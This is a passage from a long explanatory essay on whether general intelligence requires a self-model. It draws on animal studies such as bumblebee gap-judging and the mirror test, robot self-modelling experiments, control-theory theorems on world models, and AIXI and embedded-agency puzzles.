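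Even if Jaynes was right, the first city dwellers would have lacked only part of a self-model. He allowed that they had names and stable identities, knew where they were and had expectations about what would happen next. They would have lacked reminiscence, an imagined future and an idea of themselves that told them what they could and could not do. They would still have had bodily self-models. A voice that gives a man useful orders has to draw on information about what he can do, so their minds would also have contained a good deal of information about them, though they would not have recognised it as their own.

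Jaynes's theory also suggests that these people coped badly with change. He thought the system worked while society was stable and broke down under overpopulation, mass migration and the spread of writing. He called what followed a "cognitive explosion". If he was right, people built and governed early cities without a reflective self-model, but gaining one seems to have made their intelligence more general by helping them cope with the unfamiliar.

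### The economy argument

Jaynes considered a weaker version of his theory, in which consciousness arose early and existed alongside the voices. He rejected it partly because he saw no need for consciousness if the voices were already making the decisions. Dennett makes a similar point when he says that the cuckoo chick does not need to know the reasons for what it does. An animal has to grow and feed the nervous tissue that maintains a self-model, and update the model as its body and abilities change. Natural selection should therefore favour a self-model only where the benefit of better decisions outweighs these demands.

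Suppose that an animal makes a hundred risky jumps in a season, and that each misjudged jump wastes 10 units of energy. A fixed rule, such as never jumping a gap longer than its body, is right 95 times. A model of its own jumping ability is right 98 times but takes 50 units to build and maintain. The model saves only 30 units on jumps, so the animal is better off with the rule. If the animal's strength varies a lot over the season, the rule might be right only 70 times. The model would then save 280 units, far more than the 50 it takes to build and maintain.

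The example suggests that bodily self-models should be common, because most animals move, grow and sometimes get hurt. Reflective ones should be rarer, because an animal gains little from remembering its own past mistakes if it faces the same few problems every day and inherits good solutions to them. This could explain why some clever species fail the mark test, though failing it does not show that an animal lacks a self-model. The economy argument thus casts doubt on reflective self-models in most species, but not on bodily ones. Skilled adults who act well without attending to themselves may also be saving effort, but they still have self-models they can use when something goes wrong.

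Neither Dennett nor Jaynes estimates the resources a self-model requires, and the argument depends on that figure. If a learner that builds a good world model needs almost no extra resources to represent itself, leaving out the self-model saves little. The argument is also weakest for generally intelligent animals, the case that matters most here. A specialist can rely on fixed rules because its problems rarely change, but a generally intelligent animal keeps meeting problems for which it has no rule, and information about its own abilities is most likely to be worth the resources in those situations.

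## Two intermediate views: a minimal self-model, and a self-model as by-product

Herbert the can-collecting robot, the cuckoo chick and Jaynes's city dwellers may all have lacked a reflective self-model, but none clearly lacked information about its own body. This pattern fits the minimal view, which requires only a bodily self-model. The by-product view holds that learning tends to produce a self-model, whether or not intelligence needs one.

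### Telling one's own movements from the world's

When an animal moves, it changes what it senses. When a woman looks from one end of a shelf to the other, the image of the shelf sweeps across her retina, much as it would if someone had pushed the shelf. She needs to get out of the way only if the shelf itself moved. Biologists use "reafference" for sensory changes that an animal causes itself and "exafference" for changes that come from outside.

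In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed a way for a nervous system to separate the two. Suppose that the woman's brain orders her eyes to turn 10 degrees to the right. It also sends a copy of the order, the efference copy, to the areas that process vision. There a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory results of an order, works out that the image should shift 10 degrees to the left. The eyes turn, and the image of a cat on the shelf shifts only 7 degrees to the left. Counting rightward shifts as positive, the brain subtracts the prediction from what happened:

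remainder = −7° − (−10°) = +3°

The brain treats the remainder as motion in the world, so the woman sees the cat walk 3 degrees to the right. The image of the shelf shifts by the full 10 degrees, so the remainder is zero and the shelf appears to stand still. If she gently presses the side of her eye with a finger, the eye moves without a command from her brain. The brain then has no prediction to subtract, and the room seems to jump.

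Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea on flies. A fly turns to follow a scene that moves around it, but not one that appears to move only because the fly itself is turning. *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts that they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the motion it saw, and the fly circled continuously once it had started to turn. Subtracting the expected motion from the motion seen explains this. A fly that turns 10 degrees to the right expects the scene to shift by −10 degrees but now sees a shift of +10, which leaves +20. It turns further right to follow this apparent motion, and each turn produces another error.

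Many researchers now prefer the broader term corollary discharge, because the signal is often not an exact copy of the order. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, report such signals in animals from nematode worms to humans. A single neuron damps a cricket's hearing while the cricket chirps. When people say "ah", their auditory cortex responds less than when they hear a recording of themselves. The reduction disappears if experimenters distort the voice as the person speaks, so the signal must carry a prediction of how the voice will sound.

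A forward model of this kind meets the definition of a bodily self-model, because it represents how one's own movements affect one's senses and uses that to interpret sensory input. The cricket's neuron is more like a switch, since it may indicate little more than that the cricket is chirping.

Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, think that not every moving animal needs even that much. A comb jelly, a simple sea animal, has a small weight resting on four groups of tiny beating hairs. When the animal tilts, the weight presses harder on some of the hairs, their beating changes, and the animal rights itself. This works equally well whether a wave or its own swimming tipped it, so the animal does not have to tell the two apart. Jékely and colleagues conclude that corollary discharge evolved later than the use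 of self-caused sensation. They credit simple animals with a "body-self", a way of linking movement and sensation that lets the animal act as one unit. An animal can be organised in this way without representing anything about itself.

Movement alone therefore does not establish the minimal view, but learning provides a better argument for it. Suppose a crow pulls a string just as a gust shakes the branch, and a piece of food falls. The crow can find out whether pulling the string releases food by pulling again on a calm day, but only if its brain keeps some record of when it pulled. Any animal that learns what its actions do in unfamiliar settings needs at least this minimal representation of its own behaviour. The comb jelly does not need one because it has an inherited response to a problem that never changes.

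### Bumblebees at narrow gaps

Keeping track of one's actions is easier than knowing one's size. Bumblebees are a useful test of how large a brain it takes to know one's size, because their brains are tiny and workers from the same colony can differ sevenfold in weight. For *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment* (2020), Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues trained bees to fly along a tunnel 30 centimetres wide between their hive and a feeding area. As a bee flew home, she found a thin wall across the tunnel with a slot in its upper half. The slot had one of seven widths from 20 to 60 millimetres, in random order, and the researchers removed the wall after each flight so that the bees could not get used to it. They filmed 400 flights by bees with wingspans of 18 to 33 millimetres.

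The bees first faced the slot and flew from side to side in front of it, then went through. A bee's body is about half as long as her wingspan, according to *Information Is Where You Find It*, so she can make herself much narrower by flying sideways. When the slot was narrower than 30 millimetres, all the bees turned fully sideways. At 60 millimetres, only the larger ones tended to turn. In between, large bees turned more than small ones.

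Ravi and colleagues found that a single curve described how far bees of every size turned, once the width of each slot was divided by the bee's wingspan. A 40-millimetre slot, for example, is two wingspans wide for a bee that measures 20 millimetres but only 1.3 wingspans wide for one that measures 30. The same ratio predicted how long the bees inspected the slot. Their fitted curve implies that a bee inspected a slot one wingspan wide for about three and a half times as long as a slot two wingspans wide. *Gap affordance judgments in bumblebees* (Giurfa and Luyat, 2021), a commentary on the study, points out that people behave similarly. Whether broad or slim, they start to turn their shoulders when an opening is less than about 1.3 times as wide as they are.

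The bees clearly took their size into account, but Ravi and colleagues warn that this need not mean they have an internal model of their bodies. A bee could measure the slot directly in wingspans. Suppose she has learned from experience that a certain sideways movement carries her five wingspans a second. If she takes 0.4 seconds to slide from one edge of the slot to the other, the slot is two wingspans wide, and nothing in her brain has to represent 20 millimetres. Insects do seem to learn such scales. Ravi and colleagues cite studies in which young locusts and fruit flies calibrated what they saw against the length of their stride and remembered the result.

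It is less clear how bees would learn the scale. Ravi and colleagues doubt that trial and error is enough, because a bee cannot repair a torn wing and would need many crashes to learn when to turn and how far. Giurfa and Luyat reply that a foraging bee constantly brushes against grass and leaves without serious damage, so she gets plenty of practice.

A learned scale of this kind is arguably a very small bodily self-model, because it is a stored quantity that depends on the bee's size and guides her flight. Researchers could learn more by changing a bee's width and seeing whether she adjusts only near slots or in everything she does. Some flying insects don't need even this much. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes orchid bees, which live in dim rainforests and appear to judge gaps by brightness, a quicker and simpler method.

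The bee study makes the minimal view hard to refute, because if an insect can take its own size into account when it acts, almost any generally intelligent animal will be able to as well. Dogs and elephants have passed related tests in which their own bodies were the obstacle. Bumblebees are not generally intelligent, though, so the study shows that a rudimentary bodily self-model takes few neurons, but not that general intelligence depends on one.

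### A self that comes in parts

The minimal view treats the bodily self-model as a foundation, an idea that the pattern theory of self rejects. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher developed the pattern theory for humans, and he is one of the group, Laurenzi and colleagues, that applies it to animals. The theory's elements are bodily processes, a basic sense of owning one's body and causing one's actions, emotions, relations with others, cognitive capacities such as self-recognition, reflection on one's own desires, life stories, ties to tools and belongings, and social norms. Each species has its own mixture of these. On this account, ants probably have no life stories and do not reflect on themselves, while octopuses have weak social selves but strong ties to objects they use as tools. Elephants may have something like a life story, since they return to places where members of their herd have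 roamed.

Laurenzi and colleagues interpret some of their examples generously. They count a hermit crab's use of a shell as an aspect of its self, and they take tool modification by New Caledonian crows as evidence of reflection, though a crow could trim a twig to the right shape by thinking only about the twig.

The theory describes what makes up a self, so it does not conflict directly with the claim that general intelligence needs a bodily self-model. Such a model could be unnecessary for having a self but still necessary for general intelligence. The theory also gives researchers separate scales on which to compare species, so they can check which scores, if any, rise with the range of problems a species can solve. A single scale from no self to a full human self would not show that a species was high on one aspect and low on another.

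### Self-models that come from prediction

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI and neuroscience, proposed a version of the by-product view in a 2024 series of blog posts on what he calls intuitive self-models. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* presents it as an application of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from its mistakes.

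Byrnes starts from the fact that a brain learns to predict when its own concepts will become active. For a passive observer, the causes are all external. A street-corner camera with a concept of a bus would only need to learn when buses come. But a woman may think of coffee because she smells it, because she is tired, or because she is putting off a phone call. To predict when the idea of coffee will come up, her brain also has to learn patterns in her moods, habits and trains of thought, and a model of those patterns is a model of her.

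Byrnes's account does not require the self-model to be useful for anything except prediction. Graziano, whose work Byrnes draws on, thinks that the brain models its attention in order to control it. Byrnes instead argues that the brain forms this model because it can attend fully to only one thing at a time, and a good predictor will learn this regularity as it would any other. The result is a concept of awareness as a container with room for one thought.

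Byrnes says that any system that starts its own actions and learns by prediction has an incentive to model its body and its mind. He does not say that it will succeed, since a learner can miss a useful pattern and no model inside a brain can predict everything the whole brain will do. He expects a zebrafish's self-model, if it has one, to be very different from a person's. People's self-models may vary too. One person may experience inner speech as her own thinking and another as somebody else's voice, which would be a milder form of the voices that Jaynes attributed to the first city dwellers.

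iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* makes a stronger claim. A predictive brain has to model the causes of its input, the agent is one of those causes, and so a self-model is a requirement. But a system may allow for the effects of its actions only implicitly, like the hiker who predicts where she will land without storing her limit as a separate fact.

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) illustrates the difference with a very small neural network trained to predict four fluctuating signals, one of which its own output pushed up or down. Ye reports that the network learned to allow for its own actions. But when Ye trained it to register whether it had acted in the last 50 steps and then searched its internal state for that information, the search detected only 12.3 percent of the cases. Detection improved once the network received feedback about its actions, a little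 like the sense that tells a person where her arm is.

In another version, Ye trained networks to register whether they were currently acting, then stopped the training. Where the actions came from the network's own state, a readout remained 94.9 percent accurate. Where he had replaced them with random noise of a similar pattern, accuracy fell to 53.9 percent, near chance. So the networks kept information about their own actions when it helped them predict, as Byrnes would expect, but prediction alone did not produce every kind of self-representation. The result is only suggestive, because Ye is a single independent researcher and each network had fewer than 100,000 adjustable parameters.

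### Robots that learn their own bodies

The most direct test of the by-product view has come from robots, although engineers built the self-models into the first self-modelling robots. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to find out how its parts were connected. It moved, recorded its sensor readings, and formed several competing models of its own shape. It then made whichever movement would best distinguish between the models, and used the winning model to work out a way to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and worked out how to limp.

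Engineers have since extended the method. The robot in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) learned its shape and movements from ordinary video, and could detect and recover from damage. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that picks out its own body from several in view by identifying which one moves when it sends a command, then builds a three-dimensional model of it. But Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds badly degrade such models unless engineers clean up the images first.

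A robot can also recover from damage without a model of its new shape, by trying out ways of moving until one works. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares this approach with self-modelling. Trying out movements often depends on the damaged robot still behaving much as it did before. Self-modelling takes more data but copes with larger changes, and the robot can then use the model for many tasks. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) reports that the benefit of a self-model over direct learning rose steadily with the number of independent ways a robot could move (R² = 0.90). This gives some support to the economy argument, since a creature with a simple body would gain little.

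None of these results shows that a self-model appears without being built in. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for one in robots whose controllers had no self-modelling component. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and repeated the cycle many times. Comparison robots practised a single behaviour for just as long. The researchers then grouped neurons that tended to be active together and checked which groups persisted each time the task changed.

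In the robots with several tasks, one large group of neurons stayed much the same throughout and came to include about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer. The single-task robots developed no comparable group. Freezing the stable group while the robot learned something new did less harm than freezing an equal number of other neurons, but damaging it did more harm. A six-legged robot and a robotic arm showed the same pattern.

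Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a "self" because, they argue, the robot's body is the only thing all the tasks have in common. But walking, turning and hopping also share gravity and a floor, which some of the stable neurons may represent. Training the same body under changed gravity, and a new body under the same gravity, would help to distinguish neurons that represent the body from those that represent its environment. The researchers do not claim that the robot is self-aware. They found that a varied set of tasks produced a reusable core and a single task did not, as the by-product view predicts if at least part of that core represents the body.

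### Why a by-product would matter

Even if the necessity view is false, leaving a self-model out of the design may not be enough to build a generally intelligent system without one. If the by-product view is right, training on many tasks will tend to produce a self-model anyway, and the developer will have to find and remove it or keep the system from learning about itself. The same issue arises for language models, which learn by predicting text, some of which is about language models. The problem would be smaller for a narrow system trained on one task.

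On the by-product view, the same learning produces both cleverness and self-representation, so clever species might usually represent themselves even if their cleverness did not depend on it.

### Where the four views part

The views make different predictions about five empirical questions. The table uses the strong form of the necessity view, which holds that general intelligence requires a reflective self-model.

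| Question | Necessity | Dispensability | Minimal | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does pursuing many goals force an agent to model itself? | Yes, including its own abilities and goals | No | Yes, but only its body and actions | No, but learning to pursue them usually produces a self-model |
| Do species that recognise themselves solve a wider range of problems? | Broadly capable species should all have a reflective self-model, so failures at the mirror need another explanation | Not reliably | Not necessarily, since a broadly capable species may have only a bodily self-model | Usually, with exceptions |
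| Do children become broadly competent before they recognise themselves? | Not if self-recognition marks the start of a reflective self-model | They can | They can, if they already have a bodily self-model | They can, since the self-model grows out of learning |
| Do understanding others and monitoring one's own thinking depend on a self-model? | Yes | No, because cues from behaviour and from the task are enough | Not on a reflective one | They may use one that is already there |
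| What survives when a person's self-model fails? | General intelligence should fail with it | General intelligence can survive | It can survive the loss of a reflective self-model but not of a bodily one | It can survive, unless the person has come to rely on the self-model |

The by-product view is compatible with the dispensability view, and adds a prediction about how often general intelligence and a self-model will occur together. It differs from the necessity view mainly in the last row. Both views expect capable learners to have self-models, but only the necessity view expects them to lose their general intelligence without one. Even there, a single patient's case can be misleading, because an injury that damages the self-model may also damage other abilities.

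## Whether pursuing many goals forces an agent to model itself

Only an argument about agents in general could show that intelligence requires a self-model. Since 1970 researchers have tried to prove that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it, and recent theorems of this kind cover agents that pursue many different goals. All these theorems are about models of the environment, so they apply to self-models only to the extent that the agent is part of the environment it has to model.

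### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady. Suppose a greenhouse heater has a high setting that holds the greenhouse at 20 degrees on cold nights and a low setting that does so on mild nights. A regulator that always matches the setting to the weather keeps the temperature constant, and anyone who looks at the dial can tell whether the night is cold or mild. Conant and Ashby counted this kind of correspondence between regulator and system as a model.

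They prove less than their title states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. If the greenhouse has two identical heaters and the regulator tosses a coin each cold night to choose between them, the temperature stays just as steady, but the weather no longer determines what the regulator does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the "model" may contain no information about the system. If the low setting works in all weathers, the best regulator never touches the dial, so its position carries no information about the weather.

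The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formalised in control engineering in 1976, is related to the theorem but more rigorous. As Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a ship's stabiliser that fully cancels waves arriving every eight seconds needs a part that oscillates every eight seconds. The classical result holds only for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. It also requires the stabiliser to model the waves, but not itself.

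Ruffini proves a version that does not depend on linearity. It compares how far a computer could compress a record of the outcome with the regulator on and with it off. Let Δ be the number of bits that regulation saves. For a particular explanation of the record, let M be the number of bits by which knowing the regulator shortens a description of the world. Up to a constant factor, the probability of that explanation is at most 2 to the power of M − Δ. If Δ is 30 and M is 20, 2 to the power of M − Δ is about one in a thousand. A good regulator that contains no information about its world is therefore improbable but not impossible.

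### A model that may be trivial

Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They say an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It checks the temperature once a minute, switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 24, and the room warms or cools by one degree between checks. Once it has settled, its "on" state occurs only when the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and its "off" state only between 21 and 24. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. When the sensor registers 24 and the heating goes off, the belief changes to between 21 and 24, which is a reasonable response to the reading.

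The general proof works the same way. If an agent regulates successfully, it and its environment always stay within some set of acceptable combined states. Each state of the agent corresponds to a belief, which is the list of environment states that can occur with it in that set. Because the pair never leaves the set, these beliefs are never false. So every good regulator has a model in this sense, without the restriction that Conant and Ashby needed.

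The conditions of this result are easy to meet. A doorstop holds a door open, so it is a good regulator, but it has only one state and therefore only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop has a model but call the model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as a mammal that keeps its blood warm. Even then the model is of the environment, because a belief is by definition a list of environment states. Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is the whole mammal, its shivering corresponds to a belief about the weather. If the agent is only the brain, the body is part of the environment, and the same shivering can correspond to a belief about the body. The second boundary gives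 the brain something like a bodily self-model, though possibly a trivial one, but neither boundary gives the brain a model of itself.

### The proof that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind require much more of an agent than steady regulation, and they reach a stronger conclusion. They asked whether Brooks was right that intelligent behaviour is possible without a model of the world.

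The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The environment's rules never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach some goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 72 percent of the time. The same δ has to apply to every goal up to depth n.

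The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door ten times, and the door opens on 30 percent of pushes. Before it starts, the robot can press a left button, which commits it to the door opening at most r times, or a right button, which commits it to more than r.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
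| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

A perfect agent switches buttons at r = 3. Somebody who had never seen the door could offer the robot these bets and infer from the switch that the door opens about three times in ten. A robot with δ = 0.5 might choose the worse bet at r = 2 or r = 3, where it is more than half as good as the better one, but not at r = 1 or r = 4. From that robot's choices, an observer could infer only that the probability is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4.

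By repeating this for every state and action, an observer can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each reconstructed probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. At n = 50, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1, and the error is at most about 0.11. At n = 200, the denominator is 179.1, and the error is at most about 0.05. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this limit. Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough; with δ = 0.9, the limit falls to 0.05 at a depth of about 2,000.

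Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent has only immediate goals, no method can recover anything from its choices about how likely its actions are to succeed, even if it chooses perfectly. For example, a robot that only has to open a door with its next action needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often pushing works. This fits the cuckoo chick and other specialists, which can succeed without a model because their tasks do not require them to weigh long sequences of actions.

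The guarantee for every goal is unrealistic, since real agents do well at some things and badly at others. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the reconstruction still worked, and its average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a similar result for agents that do well only on average.

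*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that always tosses a coin between two bets does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker for agents that randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201, the maximum error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

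Cifuentes also covers agents that cannot see everything. The goals refer to the real state of the world, so, oddly, an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent in total darkness could then perform perfectly without knowing anything about its surroundings.

### What the world model contains about the agent

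The model that Richens and colleagues recover is partly about the agent, because it describes what the agent's actions do. A hiker who can reach any goal in the mountains must have the information that she will land in the water if she tries to jump a 1.8-metre gap, though her 1.5-metre limit may remain implicit. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. If a self-model must be something a system uses, the theorem falls just short of proving that the agent has one. But the information must at least influence the agent's choices, because otherwise nobody could recover it from them.

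If the hiker sprains her ankle, the effects of her actions change. The theorem still applies only if the state of the world includes the condition of her ankle. In that case she needs accurate predictions for both a sound ankle and a sprained one, which could fairly be called a bodily self-model. If the state doesn't include her ankle, the sprain changes the rules of the environment and the theorem no longer applies.

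Nayebi proves a similar result about memory. When an agent cannot see everything, it must remember any difference in its past that affects the predictions its goals depend on. A robot that locked a door and then left the room needs some trace of what it did, but that trace could be "the door is locked" rather than "I locked the door", so the theorem does not require the robot to remember the action as its own. Even a perfect model of this kind does not settle what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. The hiker who waded and fell could not use it to work out whether she would have made the jump that day.

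The model leaves out the agent's decision process entirely. In this setting an agent is a rule that turns a history and a goal into an action, and the states do not describe that rule. The model gives the probability that the door opens if the robot pushes, but not the probability that the robot will push. No goal requires the agent to predict its own mistakes or to cope with a change in its own program. The assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other also excludes death, since a dead agent cannot return to a state in which it was alive.

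### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that leaves itself out by design. It starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. As it gathers experience, it discounts the environments that predicted badly, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its prediction is a weighted sum:

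ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e ‖ a)

Here a is the sequence of actions, e is the sequence of observations and rewards, ν is one possible environment and w(ν) is its weight. Each ν gives a probability for what AIXI will observe given its actions, but no term gives a probability for the actions themselves. AIXI assumes that it will keep choosing the best action.

AIXI is a mathematical object that achieves the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence without modeling its own decision-making. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares AIXI to a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, and he never has to think about himself. Real agents are more like Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same kind of parts.

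The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that agents like AIXI, if built, would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", as quoted in Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*. AIXI has no hypothesis in which an event in the world alters AIXI's own computation. Some of its hypotheses do come to an end, but Rob Bensinger remarks in the discussion of his post *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that this amounts to predicting that everything will end, not that the world will go on without AIXI.

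People disagree about how much AIXI could learn about its own vulnerability. One commenter on Bensinger's post imagined an AIXI that runs on machines in several cities. It could discover that whenever somebody destroys one of its machines, it can no longer see or act in that city, and it could learn to protect the machines. Another suggested that an AIXI could watch an anvil crush its twin, but a third replied that this would be just another observation, since the watcher's own observations would continue. Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI could eventually form a concept of death, but he doubted that it could. According to the Alignment Forum, some people think that a careful change to AIXI's definition would solve the problem in practice.

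As the example of the machines in several cities shows, AIXI can learn what happens when cameras, arms and wheels break, because they are part of its environment. But it cannot represent damage to the process that does the learning. AIXI could therefore acquire a bodily self-model but not a reflective one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show that this version, which they call joint AIXI, can fail in a very simple world, where the agent presses 0 or 1 and the world returns the same digit. Ordinary AIXI learns the pattern, but they prove that for some sequences of presses, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next digit will match.

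The failure depends on an adversary choosing the presses, in a sequence that no computer program could generate. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case. A joint AIXI that chose its own actions might never produce the harmful sequence, and nobody knows whether it would learn well. Wyeth and Hutter also found that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Predicting oneself may therefore have a disadvantage, but they have not shown that it is serious. They favour another design, reflective AIXI, which can include agents like itself among its hypotheses but still needs unlimited computing power.

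Self-knowledge can also interfere with choosing. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is then true, because in logic any statement about what follows from something that never happens is true. By Löb's theorem, this circularity is enough for such a proof to exist, and a program that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. The problem affects a program that can prove things about its own code, but not people, who know themselves only roughly and take the $10.

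The strongest mathematical case for a reflective self-model comes from situations with other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that predict one another. To model the others accurately, each agent has to take account of what they expect it to do. The paper's agents therefore hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and predict both what they will observe and what they will do.

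Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world reasons that refusing earns more points whatever the copy does, so both refuse and get 1. An agent that models itself as part of the world treats its choice as evidence about the copy's, so both cooperate and get 3. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that model themselves this way settle into stable patterns of behaviour, provided the true universe is among those they consider.

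This work shows that self-prediction can help, but not that a general agent needs it. The benefit also depends on a disputed principle about rational choice. Many decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Since neither copy's choice causes the other's, they recommend refusing to cooperate. On that view, the agent that cooperates is making a mistake, even though it ends up with more points.

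### What a decisive theorem would have to prove

Whether AIXI refutes the necessity view depends on whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on computing power, which is disputed. If it should not, as Legg and Hutter hold, AIXI is a general intelligence without a reflective self-model, and the strong form of the necessity view is false. If only agents with limited resources count, AIXI is not a general intelligence. Agents with limited resources have to decide how much time and memory to spend on each problem, and Minsky thought they needed a self-model to do this. None of the theorems above covers that decision.

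The theorem of Richens and colleagues is the best support for the minimal view, assuming that the agent's body is part of the environment and that the body's condition affects whether the agent reaches its goals. It does not establish the by-product view, because it covers only what an agent must know to reach its goals and not what else it might learn in the process. Nayebi states the underlying limit, which is that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't matter to its goals.

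A theorem supporting the necessity view would therefore need goals that test self-knowledge. Suppose an agent can either attempt a puzzle itself or take a lottery ticket that wins with probability q. If it would solve the puzzle 60 percent of the time and its failure rate δ is 0.1, it must attempt the puzzle when q is below 0.54 and take the ticket when q is above 0.67. Its choices therefore show roughly how good it is at puzzles. People often face similar choices, such as whether to repair a tap or call a plumber.

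Yet the agent would make the same choices if a calculator in the room were solving the puzzles with the same 60 percent success rate. Its choices show that it has information about the solver's reliability, but not that it represents the solver as itself. Proving that a self-model is necessary would require a theorem about agents with limited computing power whose own decision process is part of the world and can be damaged or changed. The theorem would have to show that every such agent with a low failure rate over a broad range of goals represents that process differently from a tool it uses. Showing that a self-model is unnecessary would require describing one such agent that succeeds without making this distinction.

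## What the mirror test shows about self-representation in animals

Theorems about agents cannot show which animals represent themselves, so researchers have to test the animals. They mainly use the mark test, in which they mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror and watch whether it tries to touch or remove it. Passing does not prove that an animal is self-aware, and failing does not prove that it isn't, although some researchers have drawn these conclusions. A long dispute about a small reef fish illustrates why.

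### How the mark test works

Gordon Gallup's test begins with a period in which the animal lives with a mirror. At first it usually treats the reflection as another animal and threatens or greets it. Some animals then make odd, repetitive movements in front of the mirror, as if to check whether the reflection does the same. Researchers call this contingency testing. A few animals go on to use the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies that they cannot otherwise see.

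In the mirror test, the experimenter anaesthetises an animal that has already spent time with a mirror, so that it can't see or feel its face being marked. The experimenter brings back the mirror once the animal has recovered. The animal passes if it touches the marks on its own face rather than those in the mirror. In 1970 Gallup reported that chimpanzees recognised themselves and that macaques apparently did not.

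An animal might touch its face for reasons unrelated to the reflection, or notice a mark and ignore it. Researchers use three control conditions to account for these possibilities.

| Control | What the animal gets | What the control checks |
|---|---|---|
| No mirror | A coloured mark it cannot see | Whether it can feel or smell the mark, or touches that spot often anyway |
| Invisible mark | A mirror and a colourless or matching mark | Whether the feel of the mark, or the mirror alone, makes it touch the spot |
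| Directly visible mark | A mark on its hand or foot | Whether it cares about marks at all |

Many studies have left out at least one of these, most often the third.

### Apes and monkeys

Chimpanzees provide the best evidence, but even they do not pass reliably. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) cites an earlier survey of 92 chimpanzees in which only 21 clearly used the mirror to explore their own bodies, and half of those passed the mark test. Age explains part of the variation, since about three quarters of the young adults explored themselves but far fewer of the younger and older animals did.

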